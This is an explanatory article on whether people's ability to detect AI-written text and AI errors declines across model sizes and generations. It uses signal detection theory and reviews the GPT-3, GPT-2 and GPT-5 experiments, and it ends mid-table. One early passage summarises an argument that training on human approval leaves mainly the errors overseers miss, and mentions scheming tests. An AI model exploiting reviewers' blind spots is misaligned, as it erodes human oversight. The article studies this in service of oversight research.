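# Does Human Ability to Catch AI Output and AI Errors Fall as Models Improve? Detection Rates Across Model Generations

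## What a detection rate measures and why people track it

In research on how people judge artificial intelligence (AI), a detection rate is the share of AI-made or flawed items that reviewers flag as such. The reviewer may be a paid participant in an online study, a radiologist, an ordinary reader, or sometimes another AI system. Researchers have run such tests on successive language models and image generators since at least 2020, and some have found that people do worse against the newer ones.

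People track detection rates mostly because humans are expected to oversee AI systems. They approve code that AI has written, grade answers that developers then use in training, and correct AI drafts before anyone acts on them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans, while a radiologist reads the marks and overrides the wrong ones. How well this works depends on how well the radiologist can spot a wrong mark. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats reliable error detection as crucial to oversight. It recommends studying detection with signal detection theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists use to describe how observers distinguish faint signals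 from noise.

Failing oversight is hard to notice because reviewers who miss errors approve the work, just as they would if it had none. An experimenter who plants the errors knows how many there were and can calculate the share that reviewers caught. By repeating the experiment with each new model, people could notice a decline in this detection rate while they still catch enough errors to do something about it.

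### Why the rate might fall, and why the fall might mislead

Some researchers think mistakes get harder to find as models grow more capable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, largely assume this and expect people to hand more of the checking to other models in response. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, offer reasons for it in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Their paper is about AI agents that carry out alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended.

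Bowkis and colleagues mainly argue that because developers train agents partly on human approval, training removes the mistakes that human judges notice and leaves the ones they overlook. The remaining errors will therefore tend to be the kind reviewers are worst at catching. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden scheming and gives it a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Eventually, some of the agents' arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors in current AI research output are relatively easy to catch. They claim that catching errors will get harder, so measurements across model generations are relevant.

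Human oversight may also get worse as agents take more actions and reviewers lose skill. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, so human decisions have to be limited to chosen points. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that the work of overseeing erodes the skills it requires, and that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare cases that most need a skilled human.

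Critics accept the measurements but doubt that they show this. In a typical study, a stranger judges short items alone, with no tools and little at stake. Oversight, as Gaube and colleagues describe it, involves several people with different roles, warning systems, access to logs, and the authority to halt a process. Testing whether such oversight works is laborious. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast simple checklists, which may be ineffective, with experiments that require many resources and must cover diverse settings. Measuring a detection rate in a laboratory takes less work than those experiments, but it may be a poor substitute for them.

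People's ability to detect AI output can also change. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government analysts half an hour of instruction on telling real photographs from AI images, and their accuracy rose from 72% to about 82%. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two reasons readers fail to recognise AI text. The text may contain no trace of its source, in which case no reader could do better than guess, or it may contain traces that the reader doesn't use. They suggest that their human readers relied on answer length, a cue that had worked for an earlier model but no longer did. If that is the reason for a decline, practice might reverse some of it.

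Both views could be right about different tasks. Half an hour of training on the signs of fake photographs won't help a reviewer check a proof that is too advanced for them.

### Origin and error, generation and size

Studies differ in what they ask people to detect. Origin detection means judging whether a human or an AI made something. In the study by Kamali and colleagues, analysts looked at one image at a time and marked it as real or AI-generated. Error detection means judging whether an output is correct or flawed. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with an AI system that grades videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors among the system's outputs and asked experts how far they agreed with each output. Average agreement was 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the correct outputs, so the experts did notice a difference, but they rarely revised their own ratings afterwards. A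 detection rate doesn't show whether people act on the errors they catch.

A reviewer can be good at detecting origin but poor at detecting errors, or the reverse. For example, someone may not realize that a chatbot wrote a legal memo but still see at once that it cites the wrong statute. To separate the two skills, Zhao and colleagues used only human and model answers that had earned full marks, so that reviewers could not identify the source from wrong reasoning. Oversight depends mainly on error detection, but origin detection is much easier to test because the experimenter always knows who made an item, while checking that a long piece of work is correct can take an expert days. This is probably one reason why so much of the evidence concerns origin.

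A model's generation also differs from its size. A generation is a major release in a line of models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and then GPT-5. Size is the number of parameters, the numerical values adjusted during training. A developer can build one model at several sizes using much the same method. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020, so size was the main difference between the versions, and reviewers' accuracy fell as size rose. From one generation to the next, developers may change the training data, the training methods and the default writing style all at once, so a drop in detection doesn't show which change caused it.

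### Rates, ability and suspicion

Suppose a reviewer judges 200 answers, 100 of which are flawed. The detection rate, which signal detection theory calls the hit rate, is the share of flawed answers that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the reviewer flags. In origin detection, AI-made items replace the flawed answers and human-made items replace the correct ones. Accuracy is the share of all 200 judgements that are right. Because half the answers are flawed, guessing would get 50% right on average, which is the chance level. If only one answer in ten were flawed, a reviewer who never flagged anything would have 90% accuracy and a detection rate of zero.

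None of these figures on its own separates how well a reviewer tells the items apart from how ready the reviewer is to complain. Signal detection theory separates them by means of a simple model, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out compactly. Each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and the reviewer flags it whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Across correct items the evidence varies along a bell curve. Across flawed items it varies along another bell curve of the same width, centred further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centres in units of the curves' spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. Both follow from the two rates:

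d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve's area to its left. The curve is centred at 0 and has a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Half its area lies to the left of 0, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84.

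The formulas follow from placing the centre of the correct items at 0, the centre of the flawed items at d′ and the threshold at t. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items above the threshold, and its z is −t. The hit rate is the share of flawed items above the threshold, and its z is d′ − t. Subtracting the false alarm z from the hit z leaves d′, wherever the reviewer has put the threshold. Adding the two and multiplying by −1/2 gives t − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two centres.

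A d′ of zero means that the reviewer flags flawed and correct items at the same rate and so cannot tell them apart. A positive criterion, c, means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag items, and a negative c means that the reviewer flags them readily. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), a study of social media posts, c was positive because participants leaned towards calling a post human-made.

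The formulas fail when a reviewer flags everything or nothing, because z(100%) is infinite and z(0%) is negative infinity. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this fix for people guessing which of their teammates were AI. A reviewer who flags 20 out of 20 AI teammates then counts as flagging 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%, which gives a z of 1.98. The choice of fix can noticeably affect the result when each person judges only a handful of items.

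### How the rate can fall while ability stays the same

Take two reviewers who each see 100 flawed items and 100 correct ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items flagged (detection rate) | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct items flagged (false alarm rate) | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −0.25 | −0.84 |
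| d′ | about 1.09 | about 1.09 |
| c | −0.29 | +0.29 |

Suppose reviewers A and B are equally good at telling flawed work from sound work, but A is suspicious and B is trusting, so A's detection rate is 20 points higher. If A and B were the same person, tested on one model generation and then on the next, the detection rate would fall by 20 points entirely because that person had become more trusting.

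Such a shift can be reasonable. If better models make flaws rarer, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should flag less. When 10 of every 100 items are flawed, A is right 62% of the time and B 78%. But B misses four of the ten flaws while A misses two, which is a real loss of oversight if the flaws are dangerous. Instructions or incentives can move the threshold back, but a reviewer who cannot tell good work from bad needs better tools or more knowledge.

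Trust seems to vary with attitude and effort. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Neither condition obviously makes an error harder to see, but we would also need to know how many correct suggestions people rejected to tell whether they trusted the AI more or were worse at spotting its errors.

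Two reviewers can also have the same detection rate but differ in how well they tell flawed items from correct ones. A reviewer who flags 80 flawed items and 60 correct ones has the same detection rate as A, but a d′ of only 0.59. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, training raised d′ by 0.36 with no significant change in the criterion, mostly because analysts mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. Detection of AI images rose by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant, so anyone who looked only at the detection rate would have concluded that the training did very little.

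### Choosing from a pair

Some experiments remove the effect of the reviewer's threshold by design. In a two-alternative forced choice, the reviewer sees two items, one from each category, and must pick the one the AI wrote, or the one that is wrong. Because the reviewer must pick exactly one, a general readiness to flag items doesn't affect the score, and guessing gives 50%. Reviewers may still prefer one position. Zhao and colleagues used this format and counted the answer "first" as a hit when the item they had asked for came first and as a false alarm when it came second. Their c therefore measures a preference for the first or second position, not trust in AI.

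The paired format differs from ordinary oversight, where nobody guarantees that exactly one of two documents contains a mistake. It is also easier, because a pair supplies evidence from both items. A reviewer with the d′ of 1.09 from the example and a neutral threshold would be right about 71% of the time on single items and about 78% of the time on pairs. The experts in *EduPanel* were at almost the same level, since a randomly chosen planted error drew lower agreement than a randomly chosen correct output 77% of the time.

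The same advantage also raises d′. If a researcher puts the hit and false alarm rates from a forced choice straight into the formula, the result is √2 times the single-item d′, or about 1.55 instead of 1.09 for this reviewer. Zhao and colleagues calculate d′ this way, so their values need to be divided by √2 before they are compared with those from a study like Kamali and colleagues', where people judged one image at a time.

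## The 2020 GPT-3 experiment: eight model sizes and a fitted curve

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and tested whether people could tell its news articles from real ones. The researchers ran the same test on seven smaller versions of GPT-3 and fitted a curve to the results, which seems to be the first fitted trend line for human detection of AI text. All eight models are long obsolete, so the accuracy figures don't show how well people detect text from current models. But few later studies have kept so much constant across models, and anyone can redo the fit from the published table.

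Researchers had already compared model sizes by asking people whether news articles were credible. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, describes this work by Kreps and McCain at Cornell University. People found hand-picked samples from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for real New York Times articles. These figures don't measure how well people detect machine-written text, because a reader can find an article credible and still suspect that a machine wrote it.

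### How the test worked

Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines, with their subheadings, from the news site newser.com. None of the articles was in the models' training data. Each model received a headline and subheading, along with three earlier news articles as examples of the genre, and generated five articles of about 200 words for each headline. A program kept the one closest in length to the human original, so nobody could pick the most convincing one.

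Each participant judged 25 articles, about half of them written by AI. There were two quizzes, and each headline appeared with its human article in one and its AI article in the other. Participants chose from five answers, ranging from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy is the share of answers that were correct, excluding "I don't know".

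About 80 people in the United States took the quiz for each model. They were recruited through Positly, which keeps a list of reliable workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, and earned $12 for a task expected to take an hour, based on pilot runs. A ninth group took the quiz with articles from a deliberately bad control model, which had 160 million parameters, was given no example articles and generated text with more randomness. If people had missed these articles too, inattention could have explained the low scores on GPT-3's articles.

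The paper's Appendix E lists 718 recruits, of whom 97 were excluded for failing an internet check question, leaving 621. Its table of the nine groups shows the same 97 exclusions, but the recruits add up to 713, a discrepancy too small to matter here.

| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval | "I don't know" | Participants kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (deliberately bad) | 86% | 83–90% | 3.6% | 69 of 76 |
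| 125 million parameters | 76% | 72–80% | 4.9% | 73 of 80 |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% | 6.0% | 73 of 80 |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% | 8.7% | 57 of 81 |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% | 7.5% | 65 of 79 |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% | 7.1% | 69 of 80 |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% | 6.2% | 71 of 76 |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% | 7.1% | 68 of 81 |
| 175 billion (full GPT-3) | 52% | 49–54% | 7.8% | 71 of 80 |

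People judging text from the full GPT-3 were barely more accurate than chance, and the confidence interval includes 50%, so they may have been guessing. The control result suggests that participants were trying. Even so, they got one in seven judgements wrong when the AI text was deliberately bad, so a realistic ceiling for this task is nearer 86% than 100%.

Brown and colleagues published accuracy but not separate detection and false alarm rates, so we have to infer sensitivity (d′). For a reviewer with a neutral threshold, 76% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4, and 52% to about 0.1. People probably didn't keep their ability and just become more trusting, because a reviewer with a d′ of 1.4 would have to flag only about 4% of the AI articles for accuracy to fall to 52%.

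Nor did people give up on the harder articles. They spent more time per article as the models got larger, and still did worse.

Earlier work had found that people detect AI text better when they see more of it, so Brown and colleagues repeated the test with longer articles. They used 12 world news stories from Reuters, averaging 569 words, and AI versions averaging 498. To encourage close reading, they showed each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, and added comprehension questions. They recruited 160 new people and excluded 36. Accuracy was 88% for the control model and again 52% for the full GPT-3, with an interval of 48 to 57%. They tested only these two models, so there is no curve for longer articles.

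### What the design held fixed, and what it left out

Every group did the same task with the same headlines and human articles, and all the reviewers came from the same pool. The tests all took place in 2020, so readers didn't gain years of practice with AI text between one model and the next. The models differed mainly in size, so size is the obvious explanation for the fall in accuracy.

Even in this experiment, accuracy doesn't fall steadily as models grow. It rises from 61% at 350 million parameters to 68% at 760 million, then drops to 62% at the next size. The group for the 760-million model had the most participants excluded, 24 of 81, and those who remained may have been unusually good at the task. The choice of articles could also explain the rise, because each model contributed only one article per headline and some were much easier to identify than others. For the full GPT-3, accuracy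 was 12% on a story about a split in the United Methodist Church and 61% on one about Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo, which keeps repeating the same sentence about changing your mind. The published intervals account for differences between participants but not for chance variation in the articles each model produced, so they are probably too narrow.

The 24-point fall from the smallest model to the largest is too big to be noise of this kind. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues also found a decline, using a different task. They showed students a passage one sentence at a time and asked them to say where the text switched from a human author to a model. On short stories, students did worse when the model was the largest GPT-2 than when it was the smallest.

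But the GPT-3 experiment compared sizes within one model family rather than generations, and a later model can be small and still write well. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had people rate news fragments from six later models on a scale from machine to human. The average rating was near the midpoint for all six, including open models with about 7 billion parameters. The GPT-3 results suggest accuracy of 57 to 59% at that size. The comparison is loose, because about 98% of the fragments were AI-made and a rating near the midpoint isn't an accuracy. Still, parameter counts alone aren't enough to place those models on the 2020 curve.

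The settings that control how a model picks each next word also affect how many errors readers find. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, varied these settings for GPT-3 and had crowd workers mark errors in news paragraphs. With the worst settings, GPT-3's paragraphs had more marked errors than those of GPT-2 XL, a model with about a hundredth of the parameters. With the best settings, they had about as few as human paragraphs. The study measured visible errors rather than whether readers could tell that a machine wrote the text, but it suggests that a curve of detection against model size holds only for one way of generating the text.

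### Two curves through the same points

Brown and colleagues fitted a power law of the form ax^−b, where x is model size. Under such a law, accuracy falls by the same proportion each time size grows tenfold. Taking logarithms of both size and accuracy turns the law into a straight line with slope −b, and ordinary least squares then finds the line that best fits the points. Doing this with the eight averages in the table, and leaving out the control, gives

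accuracy ≈ 64% × N^−0.046

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size cuts accuracy by a tenth of its value. The formula gives about 51% for the full GPT-3 and about 46% for a model ten times larger. It crosses 50% at around 250 billion parameters and then keeps falling towards zero.

A power law can also describe only the part of accuracy that lies above chance. Subtracting 50 from each average before taking logarithms gives

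accuracy ≈ 50% + 13 points × N^−0.32

Here each tenfold increase in model size roughly halves people's remaining advantage over guessing. Their accuracy would be about 52% for the full GPT-3 and 51% for a model ten times larger, and would never fall all the way to 50%.

| Parameters | Published accuracy | Power law on accuracy | Power law above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 76% | 71% | 76% |
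| 350 million | 61% | 67% | 68% |
| 760 million | 68% | 65% | 64% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 64% | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 61% | 59% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 59% | 57% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 57% | 56% |
| 175 billion | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| 1.75 trillion (extrapolated) | none | 46% | 51% |

Both curves fit the data about equally well. The root-mean-square error is 3.3 percentage points for the power law on accuracy and 3.2 for the power law above chance, and both fit the 350-million-parameter model worst. The experiment therefore can't settle which curve is right, even though the first predicts that people will eventually do worse than guessing and the second predicts that they will end up guessing.

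A fairer test of a trend line is whether it predicts a point it wasn't fitted to. When fitted to only the seven smaller models, the power law above chance predicts about 53% for the full GPT-3, inside the observed interval of 49 to 54%. The power law on accuracy predicts about 49%, at the interval's lower edge. Either curve could therefore have forecast the full model's result to within about 3 points, even though that model is 13 times larger than the largest of the seven. That is decent for such noisy data, but the case was easy because the task, pool of readers and model family were the same and accuracy was already close to its floor.

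### Can accuracy go below chance?

Developers train language models to match human text. If the match were perfect, readers could only guess, which suggests that accuracy has a floor at 50%. Accuracy well below 50% would mean that people still notice differences between the two kinds of text but mistake which is which, giving a negative d′. A reviewer who is right 46% of the time could reach 54% by reversing every answer.

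Brown and colleagues wrote that accuracy might drop below 50% if a model consistently wrote more impressive articles than people do, and added that many individual participants had scored below 50%. Those scores are weak evidence, because someone who guesses on 25 articles will get fewer than half right about half of the time.

Later evidence is stronger. Dugan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky in which annotators rated GPT-3's output as more human-like than text by humans. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models released from 2019 onwards, and two passed as human more often on average than the human writers did. In 2025, accuracy also fell below chance in live conversations with chatbots.

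Accuracy therefore has no general floor at exactly 50%. The power law fitted to accuracy is still implausible, because it approaches zero, where readers would be wrong about every article. A low detection rate also doesn't establish below-chance accuracy. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes readers as below chance because they recognised only 44.6% of truthful AI news fragments as AI-made. Without the false alarm rate, the share of human-written fragments that readers called AI-made, this result could just reflect reluctance to call anything machine-written.

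### GPT-2 against GPT-3

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) directly compared GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, with the full GPT-3. GPT-3 is still more than a hundred times larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a new generation from the effect of scale. It does show whether the drop in accuracy extends beyond news.

The study used short stories, local news articles and recipes, and cut each passage at the first sentence ending after 100 words. Each kind of text had 50 human passages and 50 from each of two models. The reviewers were 780 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. Each read five passages of one kind, some by people and some by one of the two models, and rated them from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", with no option to say they didn't know.

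Reviewers' accuracy was 58% for GPT-2 and 50% for GPT-3. It fell from 62% to 48% on stories, from 57% to 51% on news, and from 55% to 50% on recipes. Reviewers didn't seem to notice they were doing worse, since they chose one of the two "definitely" answers about half the time with either model. That would be worrying in an oversight setting, because confident reviewers have little reason to ask for help.

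Clark and colleagues also published the detection rate and the share of texts that reviewers called human. Half the texts were AI-made, so the share of all texts flagged as AI is the average of the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Reviewers in the GPT-3 groups flagged 35.4% of all texts and 35.7% of the AI ones, which implies a false alarm rate of 35.1%. The table gives false alarm rates calculated this way for every condition, averaged over the three kinds of text. The last three rows are for reviewers who had some training first.

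| Model and training | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, none | 58% | 48% | 32% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3, none | 50% | 36% | 35% | 0.0 |
| GPT-3, instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 0.1 |
| GPT-3, examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 0.3 |
| GPT-3, comparison | 53% | 50% | 45% | 0.1 |

From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the detection rate fell by 12 points while the false alarm rate rose slightly. If reviewers had only become more trusting, both rates would have fallen. So reviewers had lost the ability to tell the texts apart, though they had little of it even with GPT-2.

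The reviewers' reasons help explain why. Clark and colleagues analysed 150 comments from reviewers in the GPT-3 groups and found nearly twice as many about form, such as spelling and style, as about what the text said. But GPT-3 already wrote fluently, so form did little to distinguish its text from human writing. Reviewers also drew opposite conclusions from the same features. Some took good grammar as proof of a human author, while one decided that a person must have written a passage because it lacked an Oxford comma, which the reviewer expected a computer to include. Many underestimated what models could do by then, which is consistent with reviewers labelling about two thirds of all texts human.

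The 51% on news is close to the 52% that Brown and colleagues found, but Clark and colleagues warn that the two aren't directly comparable because the set-up, texts and participants differed. The gap is wider for the older model, GPT-2 XL. Accuracy on its news was 57%, while Brown and colleagues found 62% for the GPT-3 version of about the same size. Plotting these last two figures by year would make detection appear to improve from the 2019 model to the 2020 one.

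### Does a little training help?

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new reviewers, using only the GPT-3 and human texts. One group read extra instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes, with a warning that grammar and style could mislead. Another did three practice rounds and saw the right answer with an explanation after each. A third practised on three pairs of texts, each with a human text and an AI text that began from the same prompt.

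The practice rounds raised accuracy the most, to 55%. This was the only statistically significant improvement, and it wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The gain was about 9 points on stories and only 2 on news. Practice with pairs raised the detection rate from 36% to 50%, as much as the practice rounds did, but it mostly made people more suspicious, since false alarms also rose from 35% to 45%.

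The 55% figure doesn't show the limit of what training can do, because it came from paid strangers who did at most three practice items. Clark and colleagues suggest that qualified reviewers with longer training might do better. Dou and colleagues paid each worker $40 to complete a long training and qualifying test, and accepted those who scored at least 90 out of 100. With all models on the same settings, the accepted workers found more errors in GPT-3's news paragraphs than in human ones. In the experiment by Dugan and colleagues, students who had a detailed guide and earned course credit for high scores improved as they played, while those who had only basic instructions and got the same credit whatever they scored didn't.

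The 2020 curve describes untrained members of the public, and results with later models suggest that a curve for skilled readers could look quite different. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) sought the upper bound of human accuracy, and its 19 annotators averaged 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages. Some people who use AI a lot for their own writing have come close to a perfect score.

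## GPT-4 and GPT-5 put through the same test

Few researchers have put two recent generations of a model through the same test. Zhao and colleagues did so with GPT-4 and GPT-5, and people were clearly worse at telling GPT-5's answers from human ones. The researchers also measured how much the AI and human answers still differed, to check whether people failed because the differences had disappeared or because people overlooked them.

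### Two answers to one story

The texts were answers to the Strange Stories, a psychological test of how well someone reasons about other people's thoughts and feelings. In each story a character says or does something that isn't literally true, and the test-taker explains why. In one example from *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such tests, a mother brings her ungrateful daughter her favourite meal and says, "That's what I call politeness!" Markers give each explanation 0, 1 or 2 points.

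In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave the stories to GPT-4 in 15 separate chats in April 2023, and to 50 people that June and July. Zhao and colleagues reused the answers to eight of these stories. They also collected 120 new answers to the same eight stories from GPT-5, and new answers from 53 people.

The researchers used only answers with full marks, which excluded one of GPT-4's 120 answers, none of GPT-5's, and about a quarter of the 400 human answers in the first set. They then matched each remaining AI answer with a human answer to the same story, which gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

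The reviewers were native English speakers from the recruitment site Prolific, 1,904 for the GPT-4 pairs and 1,920 for the GPT-5 pairs. Each read one story and only one pair of answers, so nobody could improve with practice during the test. They knew that a person had written one answer and an AI the other. Half had to pick the AI's answer and half the human's. All of them then rated their confidence and explained their choice. Four people judged each combination of pair, answer order and question.

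### How far sensitivity fell

| Question | d′ with GPT-4 (95% interval) | d′ with GPT-5 (95% interval) | Correct with GPT-4 | Correct with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is the AI's? | 1.36 (1.18–1.53) | 0.77 (0.54–0.99) | 75% | 65% |
| Which answer is the human's? | 1.10 (0.93–1.28) | 0.27 (0.07–0.48) | 71% | 55% |

The percentages are converted from d′, which in this study is √2 times the single-item value. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives that factor by treating each pair as a point on a plane, with evidence from the first item on one axis and from the second on the other. If s is the reviewer's single-item d′, pairs with the AI answer first centre on (s, 0) and pairs with it second centre on (0, s). These points are √2 × s apart.

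Zhao and colleagues do not divide d′ by √2. On their scale, a reviewer with no preference for the first or second answer is right with a probability equal to the area under the standard bell curve to the left of d′/2. For a d′ of 1.36, that is the area to the left of 0.68, or 75%. If they had divided by √2, the same d′ would mean 83%.

The conversion is still approximate. The researchers calculated d′ separately for each pair, from only four judgements in each order, and applied the usual correction of adding half a judgement to every count. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) found in simulations that this correction consistently makes d′ too low. Allowing for that bias would raise the 75% to about 77 or 78%, and the other three figures by no more than 2 points.

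None of this changes the basic finding. Going by the published intervals, d′ fell from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by 0.59 on the AI question and 0.83 on the human question, each give or take about 0.3. People still did better than chance on both questions with GPT-5, but only barely on the human question.

### Why the question matters

People were better at picking the AI's answer from a pair than at picking the human's, even though choosing one means rejecting the other and a consistent reviewer would do equally well at both. Their sensitivity was higher when looking for the AI's answer by 0.26 with GPT-4 and 0.50 with GPT-5, and both differences were statistically significant. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, sensitivity fell by 43% when people looked for the AI's answer and by 75% when they looked for the human's.

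This is probably because the question changes what people look for. A similar effect appeared in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, in which hungry volunteers chose between two snacks, picking the one they wanted to eat in some rounds and the one they wanted to avoid in others. Attention affected how they used evidence relevant to the current goal, rather than simply favouring the tastier snack. Someone looking for an AI may search for habits they have noticed in chatbots, while someone looking for a human may search for signs of humanity, which GPT-5's answers could also contain.

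The question's wording may affect the decline less than 43% and 75% suggest. The two falls in d′ differ by 0.24, with a 95% interval of about −0.15 to 0.63 if the four estimates are independent. The true interval is probably narrower because the same pairs appeared under both questions, but it is still too early to conclude that people are losing the ability to recognise humans faster than the ability to recognise AI.

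### Encoding: is the information in the text?

Zhao and colleagues divide the reviewer's task into three levels. The first, encoding, is the information about its source that a text contains.

To measure encoding, the researchers described every answer by 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation, repetition and emotional language. For each pair they calculated how far the human answer differed from the AI answer on each feature. They then trained a logistic regression to identify the human answer from these differences. The regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted differences and turns the total into a probability.

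The classifier was right 98.3% of the time with GPT-4 (about 2 mistakes in 119 pairs) and 92.5% of the time with GPT-5 (about 9 in 120). People were right about 65% of the time at best with GPT-5, so the text contained far more evidence than they used.

The classifier's accuracy understates its decline, because accuracy can't change much near 100%. On the d′ scale used for people, its score fell by roughly a third, from about 4.2 to 2.9. People's sensitivity on the AI question fell from 32% of the classifier's to 27%, so most of the decline in people's sensitivity on that question could reflect weaker evidence in the text. On the human question it fell from 26% to 9%, which suggests that people also made much worse use of the evidence that remained. These ratios are rough, since one more mistake by the classifier on the GPT-4 pairs would noticeably change its d′.

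The classifier also learned from pairs whose sources the researchers had labelled, whereas people got no practice. An experimenter read the answers and marked two of the classifier's features, repetition and factual errors, by hand. The gap between 65% and 92.5% is therefore partly due to a difference in training.

### Readout: do reviewers use it?

The second level, readout, is the use that reviewers make of the information. The researchers trained further regressions to predict which answer reviewers would choose, and so estimated how much weight reviewers gave each feature. They compared these readout weights, r, with the classifier's encoding weights, e:

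alignment = (e · r) / (|e| × |r|)

The numerator multiplies the two weights for each feature and adds up the results. The denominator scales the total to between −1 and 1. Alignment is 1 when reviewers weight the features just as the classifier does, and −1 when they interpret every feature backwards. A second measure, overlap, uses the same formula but ignores minus signs, so it shows only whether reviewers rely on the informative features. If AI answers differed from human ones only in being longer, a reviewer who judged only by length but believed that people write more would have an overlap of 1 and an alignment of −1.

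Length was the main cue with GPT-4, whose answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typos. People correctly took a longer answer as a sign of AI, and their alignment was 0.78 on the AI question and 0.70 on the human question. GPT-5's answers were not reliably longer than people's. Denser punctuation and fewer typos distinguished them best, but people made little use of either and still relied substantially on length. Their alignment fell to 0.62 on the AI question and 0.35 on the human question.

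Zhao and colleagues argue that people were relying on habits learned from older models, and they cite as evidence the reviewers who used chatbots at least a few times a week. When these reviewers looked for the AI in GPT-5 pairs, they had higher sensitivity than the others and gave weight to punctuation and typos instead of length. They had no such advantage when they looked for the human in GPT-5 pairs, or on either question with GPT-4. Perhaps using chatbots teaches people what current AI writing looks like but nothing about human writing. Or frequent users may differ from other people in some way unrelated to practice.

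People have missed usable evidence before. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to identify AI-written personal profiles. Accuracy in the three main experiments was 50 to 52%, even though crowd workers rated the AI-written profiles as nonsensical more often than the human ones. Many participants took details about family and life experience as signs of a human author, although a model can easily make these up.

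GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than earlier models, so reviewers who learn to spot AI text by its punctuation may soon have to learn other signs.

### Meta-readout: can reviewers say what they used?

The third level, meta-readout, is how well reviewers' explanations match what drove their choices. The researchers had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, record which of the 12 features each written explanation mentioned and whether the reviewer took the feature as a sign of AI or of a human. Two experimenters also coded a tenth of the explanations, and their results closely matched GPT-4o's.

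With GPT-4's answers, people described their own reasoning fairly well. The alignment between the features they reported and the features that predicted their choices was 0.64 on the AI question and 0.62 on the human question. With GPT-5, the two sets of features overlapped no more than chance would produce on the AI question, even though this was the question on which people were more accurate with GPT-5. Asking successful reviewers how they decide may therefore be a poor way to write guidance for others.

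### GPT-4 and GPT-5 as reviewers

The researchers also gave the test to GPT-4 and GPT-5. Each model reviewed the pairs containing its own answers and made as many judgements as the human groups had. In the table, "alignment" refers to alignment between encoding and readout.

| Answers from | Question | People: d′ | People: alignment | AI reviewer: d′ | AI reviewer: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
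| GPT-4 | Which is the AI's? | 1.36 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
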